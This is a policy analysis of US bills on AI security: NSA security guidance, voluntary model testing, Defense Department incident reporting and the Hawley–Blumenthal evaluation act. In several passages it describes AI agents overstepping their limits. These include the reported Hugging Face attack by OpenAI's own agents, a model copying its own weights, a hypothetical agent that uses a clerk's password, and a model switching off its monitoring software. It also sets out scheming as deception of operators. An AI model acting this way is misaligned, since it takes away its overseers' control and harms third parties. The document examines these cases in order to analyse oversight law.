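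Incident reporting stays voluntary in the 2026 bill, and NIST again has one year to open a public database. Warner compares the system to aviation, where companies report problems so that others can learn from them before a disaster. To encourage reports, the bill exempts them from public-records laws and preserves trade-secret protection. This removes one reason not to report, which remains under Ross's 2026 bill. But the incident section does not protect a company from lawsuits over what it reports, whereas American pilots can avoid some penalties by promptly reporting an unintentional violation.

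NIST would have to identify the causes of each incident it reviews, including the AI system, how it was deployed and any misuse. It would also have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident, but the developer could not veto publication.

An event would now count as an incident only if it "materially increases" a risk, whereas any increase was enough in the 2024 bill. NIST would publish non-binding examples of material increases within 180 days. The warning signs at OpenAI in late May could well have qualified.

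The bill also responds to the large number of software weaknesses that AI systems now find. NIST would plan a reform of the National Vulnerability Database and start using AI to analyse its entries. NIST and CISA would then send Congress a plan that identifies what they can do under existing law or which "specific legislative amendments" they need. A bill meant as groundwork for stronger law would be expected to include this kind of instruction, but Ross's bill has no equivalent. The required plan covers only security risks, however, so neither agency would have to report whether it needed power over a model that was dangerous for other reasons.

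Another section would give the agencies in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process 90 days to evaluate whether the process can handle weaknesses in AI systems. Agencies use the process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a weakness or keep it secret for intelligence work. This matters for the testing programme because the NSA also exploits weaknesses to spy on foreign targets. The bill requires the NSA to share relevant guidance with a model's provider, but does not require it to share every weakness its testers find.

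The supply chain provisions of the 2024 bill dealt mainly with training data, including reliance on foreign workers to label it, while those of the 2026 bill concentrate on foreign theft and sabotage. Under the 2026 bill, CISA would bring companies and agencies together to develop best practices. The NSA would run a pilot programme of at least three years to share threat intelligence with AI companies that serve federal agencies. Companies could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity aimed at the supply chains of models that the government buys. The pilot would protect companies from lawsuits over any information they share in return. Another bill, which would have the AI Security Center write a playbook against theft and sabotage, partly overlaps with this one.

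### Support and prospects

The second bill has attracted less visible support than the first. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, listed no co-sponsors on 9 August. Warner's office published endorsements with his wider AI package, but none were for this bill. The lack of endorsements is weak evidence of opposition, since two of the package's other five bills had none either, but Warner's first bill had industry backing from the first day in 2024.

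Warner presents the bill as a moderate measure. He told the Senate that his agenda was about guiding innovation, "not slowing" it, and Curi notes that he has rejected a moratorium on data centres. On 4 August he and four other Democratic senators wrote a letter criticising the administration's case-by-case treatment of new frontier models (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). Their complaint supports a fixed rule such as the 21-day period, because without one officials may still pressure developers, but less predictably.

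S. 5061 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)*. On 29 July, King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. In late September the committee's chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, blocked a separate testing bill from Warner and Senator Brian Schatz, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

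The voluntary parts of Warner's bill have a better chance of passing, because the Intelligence Committee's annual authorisation bill, S. 4615, contains similar provisions. *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2026), dated 5 August, recommends that the Senate pass the bill. S. 4615 would give the AI Security Center a research test-bed that includes testing before release, start a three-year pilot for sharing threat intelligence with frontier developers and order a review of how the government handles AI vulnerabilities. The report's summary of the bill includes no requirement for companies to provide models and no fines. If Congress passed S. 4615 in that form, the center would gain the test-bed that Warner and Tillis proposed in 2024, but would still depend on companies to supply models voluntarily.

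## A National Security Agency playbook against theft and sabotage

The AI Security Center must also advise companies on how to stop foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, whether or not those companies hand over their models. In June 2025, four House members proposed requiring an "AI Security Playbook", with deadlines, reports to Congress and a study of how the government might build advanced AI in its own secure facility. In December 2025, Congress enacted a shorter version that requires guidance but sets no deadline and omits the reports and the study.

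### What the House playbook would contain

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 11 June 2025. His co-sponsors were John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House select committee on China, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat.

The playbook would cover AI systems with capabilities that, in the NSA director's judgment, would gravely threaten national security if a foreign state or another well-resourced thief obtained them. The bill's examples include systems that match or exceed human experts in hacking, biological and nuclear matters, persuasion, autonomous action or self-improvement.

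The bill defines theft broadly, to include copying a model's weights and taking its design or the main insights behind its training. The thief might hack the developer, recruit an employee or exploit the interface that ordinary customers use. A foreign company that hired an engineer to learn a secret training method could count as a thief even if the engineer took no files.

The NSA would have to identify weak points in advanced AI data centres and at the leading developers, focusing on those that ordinary computer systems do not have. For example, a model's weights must be loaded into the memory of many chips while the model runs, so a thief has more places to copy them from than if they were in a locked archive.

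The playbook would also identify which components and information would most help an adversary. Stolen weights let a thief run the model immediately, and knowledge of training methods helps them build the next one. A developer that cannot protect everything equally well would then know what to protect first.

Finally, the NSA would set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats against these systems. The bill's main duty concerns only theft, so only this general reference to cyber threats could cover sabotage. The definition of theft includes insider threats, but the bill does not require a separate plan to help private developers vet their staff.

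The NSA could put its detailed methods and intelligence assessments in a classified annex. General guidelines would go in an unclassified part for companies. The final report to Congress would need a public version and would be due 270 days after enactment, following a progress report at 90 days.

While writing the playbook, the NSA would have to review developers' security documents, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit AI facilities. It would also have to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect models from hostile states. The description fits RAND, which runs several such centres and published a study on securing model weights in 2024. The bill exempts these consultations from the law that requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings. Companies could therefore discuss their weaknesses in private, but the public could not see how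 the companies had influenced the advice.

### A study of government-run AI development

The most ambitious part of the House bill concerns AI systems that private companies may be unable to protect alone. The NSA would have to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would then analyse how the government would be involved and describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in "a highly secure governmental environment". The analysis would have to consider staff vetting and security clearances, protection of the weights, counterintelligence, and "contingency and emergency response plans".

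If the government carried out such a project, officials would control the computers and could switch off a dangerous model without needing legal power over a private company. The study therefore comes closer to preparing for an AI emergency than anything in the Ross or Warner bills, although its purpose is to prevent theft. The words "if any" would still let the NSA conclude that no level of security requires the government's involvement.

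The bill adds that its clause on levels of security does not authorise or require "any regulatory or enforcement action". This prevents an agency from treating the study as a source of power, but anyone can still use the findings. If the NSA concluded that companies could not protect the most capable models, Congress could cite that conclusion in a later law, and an agency that already had relevant powers could rely on it as evidence.

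The House Intelligence Committee copied the playbook provision almost word for word into section 411 of H.R. 5167, its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which it reported on 28 November 2025. The committee gave the NSA more time and told it to consult other agencies as appropriate, including CAISI and the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports. It also deleted the original bill's only mention of emergency planning, the phrase "contingency and emergency response plans" in the list of matters to consider.

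### The Senate's guidance

Senators Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 19 November 2025. Their offices presented it as the companion to LaHood's bill, and FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* called the document it would require a playbook. But the Senate text calls for "security guidance" and omits the study of government involvement. It also has no clause on regulatory action, though such a clause would do little without the study.

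In other respects, S. 3202 would give developers more practical help. It covers sabotage as well as theft, and extends to the AI supply chain, including training data and the computers that run models. The guidance would have to cover insider threats, including how to vet personnel, as well as protecting weights, controlling network access and resisting espionage. The NSA would also prepare classified material for briefing service providers. *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, also promises "contingency plans", but the bill does not require any.

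### What became law

Neither bill passed on its own. AGORA's copy of the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* from 20 January 2026 lists the House bill as proposed but not enacted, and its copy of the Senate bill from 11 February gives the same status. By then, Congress had enacted a reduced version of the idea as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The section is part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became law on 18 December 2025 and included that year's intelligence authorisation act.

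| | H.R. 3919 | H.R. 5167, section 411 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Playbook | Playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
| Main threat | Theft by states and other well-resourced actors | Theft by states and other well-resourced actors | Theft or sabotage by foreign states and other well-resourced actors | Theft or sabotage by hostile states |
| Study of a government-run project | Yes | Yes, without emergency plans | No | No |
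| Work with outside experts | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | At 90 and 270 days | At 180 days and one year | At 180 and 365 days | None |
| Version for the public | Required | Required | Required | At the NSA's discretion |

Section 6601 added the guidance to the center's functions. It keeps the core requirement of both bills, that the NSA identify vulnerabilities, the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary, and ways to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. It does not mention insider threats, and its strategies concern "cyber threats", so the NSA could comply without telling a company how to spot an employee bribed by a foreign intelligence service.

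The law also requires the NSA to "publish" the guidance, but lets it do so at a classified level and share it with whichever agencies, researchers and companies the director considers appropriate. A company that receives the guidance does not have to follow it. The duty to produce the guidance belongs to the AI Security Center, which the director may close from December 2027, so that duty could lapse.

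Negotiators from the two intelligence committees settled the final text. Their *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (House and Senate Intelligence Committees) neither explains why they dropped the playbook nor adds a deadline for the guidance, but it tells agencies to follow the directions in both committees' earlier reports. The same statement shows why a deadline matters. The previous year's act had ordered intelligence officials to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The committees complained that the group still did not exist and that officials had not responded to repeated inquiries, so they set a new deadline of 30 days. Without a deadline for the AI guidance, Congress would find it hard to show that the NSA was late.

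LaHood proposed asking the NSA to judge when private security is no longer enough, but Congress removed the request six months later. If the playbook had been groundwork for stronger powers, that judgement would have been its most useful part.

### What the NSA has delivered

By 5 December 2026, the NSA had not publicly identified any document as its section 6601 guidance, though the guidance may exist but be classified. The center was already publishing advice before the law required it. In late May 2025, shortly before LaHood introduced his bill, it joined other agencies in issuing guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use, according to Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*.

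The nearest match to the new duty is a joint advisory from September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The technique is common and legitimate, but American developers forbid competitors to use it on their models without permission. The advisory accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They allegedly used many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

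The advisory recommends ways to reduce the impact of such campaigns, which is part of what the sponsors wanted. But it addresses only distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer would still need the rest of the playbook to defend against a break-in or a dishonest employee.

Congress may expand the center's work for fiscal 2027, but the published plans do not revive the playbook. The House Intelligence Committee approved H.R. 9624, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 20 July 2026, and says the bill would "codify and expand" the center's role (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) adds that the bill would strengthen information sharing on AI threats and safety across the government, but does not mention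 a playbook.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on S. 4615 summarises 11 AI sections, none of which would restore the playbook or the study. The bill, the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would start the threat-sharing pilot that Warner also proposed, but the pilot could not set "standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI.

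Either bill could again be included in the annual defence act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

### When the model is the danger

All these texts treat an AI system as something valuable that an outsider might steal or damage. H.R. 3919 includes "model autonomy" and "self-improvement" among the dangerous capabilities, but only because a thief might obtain them. A model with these capabilities would qualify for better security, but the bill has no plan for protecting people from it.

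The House bill's playbook would cover a foreign intelligence service bribing an engineer to copy a model's weights to a server abroad, but probably not a model copying its own weights there during a test. The bill's definition of theft includes unauthorised replication "through any means", which might cover both cases. However, the playbook would only defend against theft by "threat actors", which the bill defines as states and other highly resourced actors. It would be a stretch to call a model one of those, and Section 6601 rules out that reading because its guidance is about hostile states.

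The Hugging Face attack is even further from theft, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out and nobody stole the company's technology. Good protection against spies might have helped somewhat, since isolated machines, restricted passwords and network monitoring can be used against an escaping agent as well as an intruder. But the two threats call for different settings. A limit on outgoing data can slow down a thief, because a frontier model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, but the same limit would not stop an agent from attacking another company with a few kilobytes of commands.

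A developer and the government both want to keep a valuable model away from foreign spies, so advice may be enough if the developer can afford to follow it. But a developer whose own model is dangerous may want to keep running or selling it. The playbook would not help officials decide when to intervene, and neither the House bill nor section 6601 would give them the power to intervene.

The NSA has nonetheless begun to address this danger without specific instruction from Congress. It has taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, and a top official wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 20 October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack, the NSA joined CISA, NIST's testing centre and other agencies in publishing advice on what they call control incidents.

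The NSA (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions outside its user's intent. Its examples are agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data without authorisation or exploit a weakness to enter another system. The guidance offers 10 practices for planning for such incidents during testing, recognising and containing them, and reporting them afterwards. The NSA now uses "super intelligence" where its earlier documents used "artificial intelligence", and has renamed its AI security center the Super Intelligence Security Center.

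This advice is much more relevant to the 2026 break-ins than section 6601 is, but it remains voluntary and depends on the developer to contain its own agents. The definition also leaves out an agent that does serious damage because its user told it to, a danger that both theft protection and better control of agents can miss.

Congress has shown more interest in this problem in the government's own systems. In their statement on the 2026 act, the intelligence committees wanted agencies to set conditions for "retraining or decommissioning" the AI they use. S. 4615 would have intelligence officials consider ways to log an agent's actions, detect unexpected behaviour and reverse unauthorised changes. It would apply to agents that can access the intelligence agencies' information, but private developers would have no similar duty for the agents they test. Separate bills cover incident reporting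 within the Defense Department.

### Why the sponsors concentrate on foreign theft

The sponsors' main concern is competition with China. LaHood told Fox News that China "has a plan to replace the United States" and that stealing data is part of it. He said America's lead in AI was short, and that DeepSeek had used distillation to take insights from American models. The agencies' September 2026 advisory supports his claim about DeepSeek. Mitchell (2025) reported in *House China select committee members introduce bill to develop AI security playbook* that Moolenaar called AI "a strategic asset". Kelly argued more broadly that the economy, defence and critical infrastructure increasingly depend on AI, so "if it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable".

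Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, endorsed the House bill as a "first step" towards stronger security at AI companies. MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"* cites research by the firm Gladstone AI, which found that cheap sabotage could disable leading laboratories for months and that attackers could steal their weights. MacKenzie adds that independent experts think the country is years away from being able to protect weights against the best-resourced states. This is good evidence that companies need help, although the sabotage findings support the Senate bill better than the House bill the group endorsed.

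Preventing theft also has a safety benefit, which the sponsors did not mention in these statements. A foreign government with a copy of a model can remove the safeguards and run the model on its own computers. An American official with authority to halt a model could order the original developer to stop, but the order would have no effect on the copy. Preventing theft therefore helps keep any future shutdown power useful, though it cannot replace one.

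That argument is weaker if companies can decline the help, and section 6601 leaves security decisions to them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility and not "a private business decision".

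## Plans and threat assessments for defence, homeland security and public health

Congress can order a federal department to do things that it has so far been unwilling to require of AI companies. A draft for the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill would make the Defense Department record failures of its own AI systems and, after the most serious failures, check the repairs before using those systems again. Other measures would have homeland security officials assess how terrorists use AI, and health officials prepare for its misuse. None of these measures would give an official power over a model that a company runs for itself or for other customers.

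### What the Defense Department would have to report

Section 1501 of a May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Defense Secretary to set up a single department-wide programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would cover AI systems within the department from development and testing to purchase and use in the field.

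An event would count as a "covered AI incident" if an AI system caused unintended operational, safety or security harm; operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission guardrails, even if nobody was harmed; materially degraded a mission's performance or reliability, in real use or in a realistic test; or behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm. The last ground covers near misses. Harm that a military department intends, such as a drone destroying its assigned target, would not make an event an incident.

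A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could have similar effects, including unauthorised or unintended behaviour. As in Ross's 2026 bill, a report does not require a malicious user or actual damage.

These definitions would easily cover an agent that escapes its test environment, if the agent belonged to the department. Four lawyers at the firm Wiley call them "incredibly broad" and point out that the draft leaves "harm" undefined (Brown, Joe and colleagues, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026). In an organisation of this size, such broad definitions could produce more reports than the staff can read, a risk NIST also faces.

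### Who reports, and with what protection

Reporting would be compulsory, unlike in the Ross and Warner bills. The secretary "shall require prompt reporting" to a designated official, who would standardise the reports, look for trends and send alerts. But the draft does not define "prompt" or specify who must report. The department would have to do both in its own rules.

The draft also creates a protected reporting channel for members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier. The department could not punish someone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". Brown and colleagues warn contractors that this may protect them less than they hope. A company that reports a failure in its own product could still lose the contract because of that failure. The clause also does not clearly protect a contractor's engineer whose employer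 objects to the report, although other whistleblower laws may help.

The lawyers also expect some companies to become more reluctant to share unfinished models with the department. That is a risk because early testing is when the department could most easily discover a problem. To reduce this risk, the draft requires procedures to protect proprietary information. It also calls for a way to quickly obtain the logs, system data and model information that investigators would need to work out why an agent behaved as it did.

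### From a report to a repair

Suppose an Army depot uses an agent built on a commercial model to schedule fuel deliveries. During an exercise, the agent cannot open a database it needs, so it finds a clerk's password in a shared folder, logs in and reroutes fuel to the wrong base. A sergeant notices before any truck leaves, but the event is still an incident because the agent operated outside its guardrails and could have caused significant harm.

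The official would first decide whether the incident calls for a response locally, by the programme that runs the agent, or across the department. A local incident would trigger no further steps under the draft. For the two higher levels, the official would coordinate whatever response seems appropriate, such as repairs, retesting or restrictions on deployment.

If many units use the same agent, the official might choose the department-wide level. The department would then have to write a corrective action plan and confirm that any repairs in the plan are in place "before continued operational use". In practice, units would have to stop using the agent until the department had confirmed the repairs.

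This is a customer's power to stop using a product and gives no authority to halt the developer. The Defense Secretary can already tell troops to stop using software. The draft would add a duty to check the repairs before troops resume using it, but the official could avoid that duty by choosing a lower level, and there would be nothing to check if the plan contained no repairs.

Meanwhile, the developer could keep selling the same model to hospitals and power companies. The draft does not require the official to warn these customers or to pass the report to NIST or CISA. The programme would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running its own agents for its own tests.

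Congress could still learn something about commercial models from the programme, because the department buys many of its AI systems from the same companies. From 2027 to 2031 the secretary would report each year on the number of incidents, trends and corrective action. Brown and colleagues write that no federal programme now monitors AI incidents comprehensively, and think this one could become a model for other agencies. That makes the programme a better basis for stricter rules than a voluntary database. But the annual report would only have to recommend changes to policies on testing, procurement, cybersecurity and deployment, without identifying legal powers the government lacks.

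### More AI, sooner

Another section of the same draft would create a framework for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Officials would have to test the systems' security and monitor them continuously. Military users could still receive a new commercial model before outsiders had had much time to find its weaknesses, which gives the department a reason to want good incident reports.

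The draft would also give the secretary a year to update the rules for autonomous weapons and for AI that helps plan operations or choose targets. The new rules would have to include requirements for operators to intervene and override a system. The section would not require the secretary to suspend any existing operation in the meantime.

MeriTalk reported that H.R. 8800 still included the incident programme after the full committee approved the bill in June. The committee vote was 44–12, and the House passed the bill 216–212 on 22 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026). Members had more than 300 amendments to consider before the House vote, so the details of the May draft may not match the final House text.

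The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, S. 4784, has different AI plans. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, it would require a strategy within 180 days for using AI to find and fix software weaknesses. The department would also name a senior official for adversarial AI by 1 March 2027 and build a structure to govern that work by 15 January 2028. These provisions deal mainly with attacks, while the House programme would also cover systems that fail without an attacker.

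### Plans already in law

The fiscal 2026 defence act contains several AI planning duties besides the NSA security guidance. One, in section 1535, required the Defense Secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

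Its members are senior defence officials, who must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are building, analyse the threats and propose policies to reduce the risks. Lawfare notes that their task extends to artificial general intelligence. The act does not define the term, which commonly means AI that could do most jobs requiring human thought. Most other planning provisions deal with systems that already exist.

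The report will arrive four weeks after the next Congress begins, early enough to inform its bills. It could explain what the military would need from a developer during an AI emergency, but the listed duties don't require this. A Defense Department committee may well concentrate instead on how to use advanced AI in war before an adversary does.

Section 1533 concerns the department's present systems. It creates a team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to develop a way of assessing AI models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also endorsed the House playbook bill, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped the section survive the final negotiations.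 The group expects systematic assessments to set "crucial precedents". They could set them for other agencies, but a 2028 deadline is slow when developers release several new models a year.

Section 1534 gave the department until April 2026 to set up a task force on AI "sandboxes", separate computing environments where staff can experiment with models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) describes the purpose as helping staff experiment with AI and deploy it, so the section is only partly about safety. The task force ends in January 2030.

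The department can influence private developers more directly through what it buys. LawAI, a research group on AI law, counts the act's physical-security and cybersecurity requirements for AI procurement among its most important AI provisions. A developer may have to improve its security to win a defence contract, which may also protect its other customers. The requirements apply only to developers that sell to the department.

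### Terrorism assessments

H.R. 1736, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security the narrower task of assessing the terrorist threat from the use of generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and similar material. The Homeland Security Secretary would write an assessment each year for five years, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Each assessment would analyse incidents from the previous year, according to PolicySoup's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025).

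The bill reached the House on 27 February 2025, and the Homeland Security Committee approved it 21–0. Its original title referred to threats from "terrorist organizations" using generative AI. As passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) refers instead to the use of generative AI "for terrorism". The change suggests that the bill would also cover attackers acting alone, which is sensible if AI gives individuals some of the expertise that once required an organisation.

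An annual assessment would help officials notice a change in terrorists' methods, such as a move from using AI to write propaganda to using it for help with weapons. It would be less useful during an attack, because it looks back over a year. Much of the best evidence would be in AI companies' records of users' requests. The bill places duties on the department, so the quality of the assessments would depend partly on what the companies chose to share.

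The House passed the bill by voice vote on 19 November 2025. The Senate referred it to its Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee the next day, and LegiScan's *US HB1736* (2025) listed no further action as of September 2026.

### Preparing hospitals for the misuse of AI

On 11 February 2025, Senators Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require the Secretary of Health and Human Services to write a strategy to prepare for and respond to public health threats from AI misuse (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025). The Senate referred it to a committee.

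Health planning covers a part of an AI emergency that a shutdown cannot. If someone released a pathogen designed with a model's help, switching off the model would not treat the people infected. Hospitals would need tests, protective equipment and drugs whether or not anyone identified the model. A plan could settle in advance who supplies them.

The health secretary can already declare a public health emergency, which makes some money available and relaxes some rules. Declaring one gives the secretary no power over AI companies, and neither would a strategy. If investigators found that a commercial model was still giving other users the same dangerous help, the health department would depend on the developer's cooperation.

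### Why plans travel in the defence bill

H.R. 1736 had broad support in the House but stalled in the Senate, which has little floor time for minor bills. No House committee member voted against it, and the House passed it under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Senate leaders can try to pass a minor bill without debate, but a single senator's objection blocks the attempt.

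The annual defence act has a much better claim on that time. Most defence authorities expire at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Policy Bill Talks Heat Up in Congress* (2025), so leaders in both chambers have a strong reason to pass the act. The Senate Armed Services Committee calls its fiscal 2027 bill the 66th in the series. Other committees take advantage of this record by adding their own legislation. The 2026 compromise also included authorisations for the intelligence agencies, the Coast Guard and the State Department, Roll Call reported, and the House passed it by 312 votes to 112.

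Planning mandates suit the defence act because they are easy to accept. A new committee or annual report costs little and does not require any company to withdraw a product, so few members would hold up the act to remove such a mandate. Developers would have a reason to lobby against a power to shut down commercial models, and their opposition would give negotiators trying to finish by December a reason to drop it.

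Even a popular provision can be removed in the final, private talks. In 2025, both chambers passed a requirement for the military's health insurance to cover fertility treatment, and the negotiators accepted it. House Speaker Mike Johnson then removed it, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). Negotiators also cut down the NSA playbook in that year's talks.

A provision in the defence bill also depends on disputes unrelated to AI. In July 2026, Senate Democrats blocked the fiscal 2027 bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). They also objected to the growth in defence spending. House Republican leaders won passage with a plan to merge the bill with a disputed measure on voter eligibility, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains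 stalled in the Senate* (2026). In mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's version. The bill could still pass, since the 2026 act also passed in December, but if it fails, the incident programme could fail with it even if no member objects to the programme.

The choice of bill affects which AI systems a provision covers. The armed services committees oversee the Defense Department and can order it to report incidents without another committee's permission. A duty on every frontier developer would also concern the commerce committees, which oversee private industry. In December 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, complained that a provision in the defence bill, on a subject their committee oversees, would endanger flight safety. The Senate passed the act regardless, so a determined sponsor could try to extend the reporting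 duty to a company's internal tests. The armed services leaders would have to want that provision enough to risk a dispute over a bill they need to finish.

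## The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation programme at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a bill that would require every developer of a very large AI model to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. It would ban developers that refuse from releasing their models. The department could not reject a model that tested badly, but within a year the Energy Secretary would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements.

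Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 29 September 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Who must take part

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, without running the tests that Warner's definition requires.

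If dangerous models come to need less computing than that, the Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which requires a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. Updating the threshold would therefore be about as hard as passing a new law.

The bill defines a developer broadly, as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including a company that has only taken steps to start a training run. A small firm that retrains another company's open model could count as a developer, even though it has never seen the original training data and could not hand them over.

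Each developer would have to participate in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary the materials needed to run it. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of how the developer designed and trained it. Training data, which Warner's bill doesn't cover, would let testers check whether a model had been trained on their questions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no security standard for storing this material and adds no protection for trade secrets.

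No developer could deploy a system without meeting both duties. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, and includes publishing an open model. The fine is at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. The bill doesn't name the official who would impose it, and has no equivalent of Warner's clause letting a developer cure a violation by withdrawing the model and giving access.

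The fine applies to breaches of the two duties as well as of the ban. A company could therefore owe $1 million a day for withholding the weights of an unreleased model, which makes the bill wider than an ordinary condition on release. The bill might have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI could have argued that a model it never intended to release was not "for use in" commerce. The Secretary would still have had to know enough to ask for information, because nothing in the bill would have required OpenAI to volunteer the warning signs its staff saw in late May.

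The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to open the programme. The developers' duties have no separate start date, and PolicyRisk reads them as applying from enactment. On that reading, developers could be legally required to join the programme up to 90 days before it opened. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The duty to participate has no end date of its own, but it would have no practical effect once the programme ended.

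### What the tests look for

The programme would offer standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, these incidents include loss of control, the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the system's designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. An attempt at any of these also counts.

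The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read literally, the "and" requires damage to all three, which the sponsors presumably did not intend. Testers would also struggle to assess this item, because they can measure how well a model does office work, but the effect on jobs depends on how employers use it.

Testers would try to get past a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. The bill calls for red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, to include experts as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Where feasible, outside assessors would run their own classified evaluations, some of them blind.

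The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The term covers a system that subverts its shutdown mechanism or removes its own safety constraints, but also one that merely behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, such as a chatbot that answers in French when told to use English. Such behaviour does not have to be severe to count, so testers could find "adverse incidents" in practically every model. This does little harm in a research programme, where testers can record how serious each failure was. But officials with the power to reject models on this basis could keep nearly all of them off the market, so Congress would need a much narrower definition before granting that power.

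### After a bad result

Suppose a developer submits a new model, and testers have it manage a simulated power station. In 12 of 100 trials, the model switches off the software that monitors it, which is a loss of control under the bill. The department would have to give the developer a formal report identifying the risk and relevant safety measures. It would also use the test data to develop recommended containment protocols, contingency plans and other precautions. The Secretary could request more material, test the model again, and describe the problem in the next report to Congress. The bill neither requires nor prohibits an earlier warning to Congress or another agency.

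The developer could release the model the next day, because it has complied with the law by participating and supplying everything the Secretary requested. The department could not make it fix the model, delay the launch or withdraw the model afterwards.

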